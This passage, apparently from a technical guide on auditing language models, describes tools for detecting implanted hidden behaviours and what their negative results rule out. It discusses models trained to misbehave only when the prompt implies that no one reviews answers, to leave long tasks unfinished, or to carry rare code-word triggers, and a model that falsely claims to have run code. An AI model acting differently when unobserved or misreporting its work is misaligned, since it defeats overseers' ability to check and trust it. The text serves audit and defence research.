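The auditor compares this ratio with the ratio for a model that presumably lacks the behaviour, or with the ratios for other behaviours in the same model. Because the trained parameters are chosen at random, the auditor doesn't need to assume beforehand that the behaviour is located in attention, in MLP blocks or in a fixed vector, but the result also doesn't show where it is located.

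Kane and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a fault that appears only when the system prompt implies that nobody reviews the answers. One version, for example, stops warning users about obvious dangers. Ten prompting attacks couldn't distinguish these models from controls without the fault, but training 5% of the parameters could, for all five faults. Four of the five models also learned their own fault much more readily than the other four faults. The exception was the model that leaves long tasks unfinished, a fault that was hard to train into any of the models.

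They then tested seven Qwen3-14B models from AuditBench, all trained on conversations and then with KTO, which was the hardest combination to audit in the main AuditBench comparison on Llama 70B models. Limited-parameter fine-tuning distinguished the seven from the original Qwen model most clearly when it updated 10 to 20% of an adapter's parameters. The training examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. For the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the examples were dismissive of internal safety checks and in favour of rapid deployment. However, the researchers had selected models whose hidden behaviour was clearly visible compared with the original, so the test left out the subtlest cases.

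The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had deliberately implanted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't run any, but a large automated search had found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for fake code execution and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours. Safety training could explain part of this gap, because it probably discourages anger and drug recommendations more strongly than false claims about code. That would make anger and drug recommendations harder to teach even if no hidden tendency were involved.

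The useful fraction of parameters varies, so the auditor has to try several. The model learns nothing with too few parameters and learns any behaviour with too many. For signs of distress in Gemma 3 27B, one experiment needed 15 to 25% of the parameters to match full training, and another needed 5%. Kane and colleagues haven't established the method's error rates or compared it with other tools in a realistic audit. The method also doesn't recover the trigger, so after a positive result the auditor knows roughly what the behaviour is but still lacks the prompt that the causal tests require.

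### Reading a negative result

A tool that finds nothing is evidence only against the kinds of behaviour it would normally detect. How much that excludes differs between tools:

| Tool | Needs the base model? | A negative result is evidence against | It doesn't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with or without scaffolding | No | Behaviour that is common on the prompts tried | Behaviour with a rare trigger |
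| Comparing outputs | Only its answers | Frequent differences on the sampled prompts | Rare differences, or ones that don't show in the text |
| Activation Difference Lens | Yes | A constant shift on ordinary text | Routing changes, shifts only at template tokens, traces weakened by mixed training data |
| Rank-one truncation | Yes | Behaviour that the model can describe once the weaker terms are gone | Behaviour spread over many terms, or that the model can't describe |
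| Honesty steering | For the published vector | Behaviour that the model knows about and conceals | Behaviour that the model can't describe |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | No, if other behaviours serve as controls | A strong tendency towards the behaviour in the examples | Any behaviour the auditor didn't think to test |

All four causal tests need the base model, and a backup route can make them fail. If the behaviour persists when an auditor restores the base model's attention weights and, separately, its prompt cache, either change might still be sufficient by itself. Only restoring both at once would show this.

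An auditor who lacks access to the weights can still compare the models' outputs through an ordinary API. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from two models to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model described the differences between each pair of answers, and the method grouped similar descriptions into hypotheses. For a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on risky financial advice, the method correctly identified that the model gave unethical or dangerous advice, although this hypothesis applied to only 3.4% of new prompts.

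The same method missed the behaviour of a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. It detected shorter and less detailed answers, a real side effect of the training, but the assumption about gender never appeared in the collected text. Few of the prompts were likely to elicit it. A second method, based on sparse autoencoder features of the answers, also missed it. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption.

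A larger sample only partly solves this problem. If a behaviour appears on one prompt in a thousand, an auditor who tries 1,000 random prompts has a 37% chance of never seeing it. With 3,000 prompts, the chance falls to 5%. But if the behaviour requires a code word that no user would normally type, even a million ordinary prompts won't reveal it.

Negative results from several tools are more convincing when the tools would fail for different reasons. Honesty steering and rank-one truncation both need a model that can describe its own behaviour, so an auditor who has tried one learns relatively little from the other. Limited-parameter fine-tuning doesn't depend on self-description, but it tests only for behaviours the auditor has listed.
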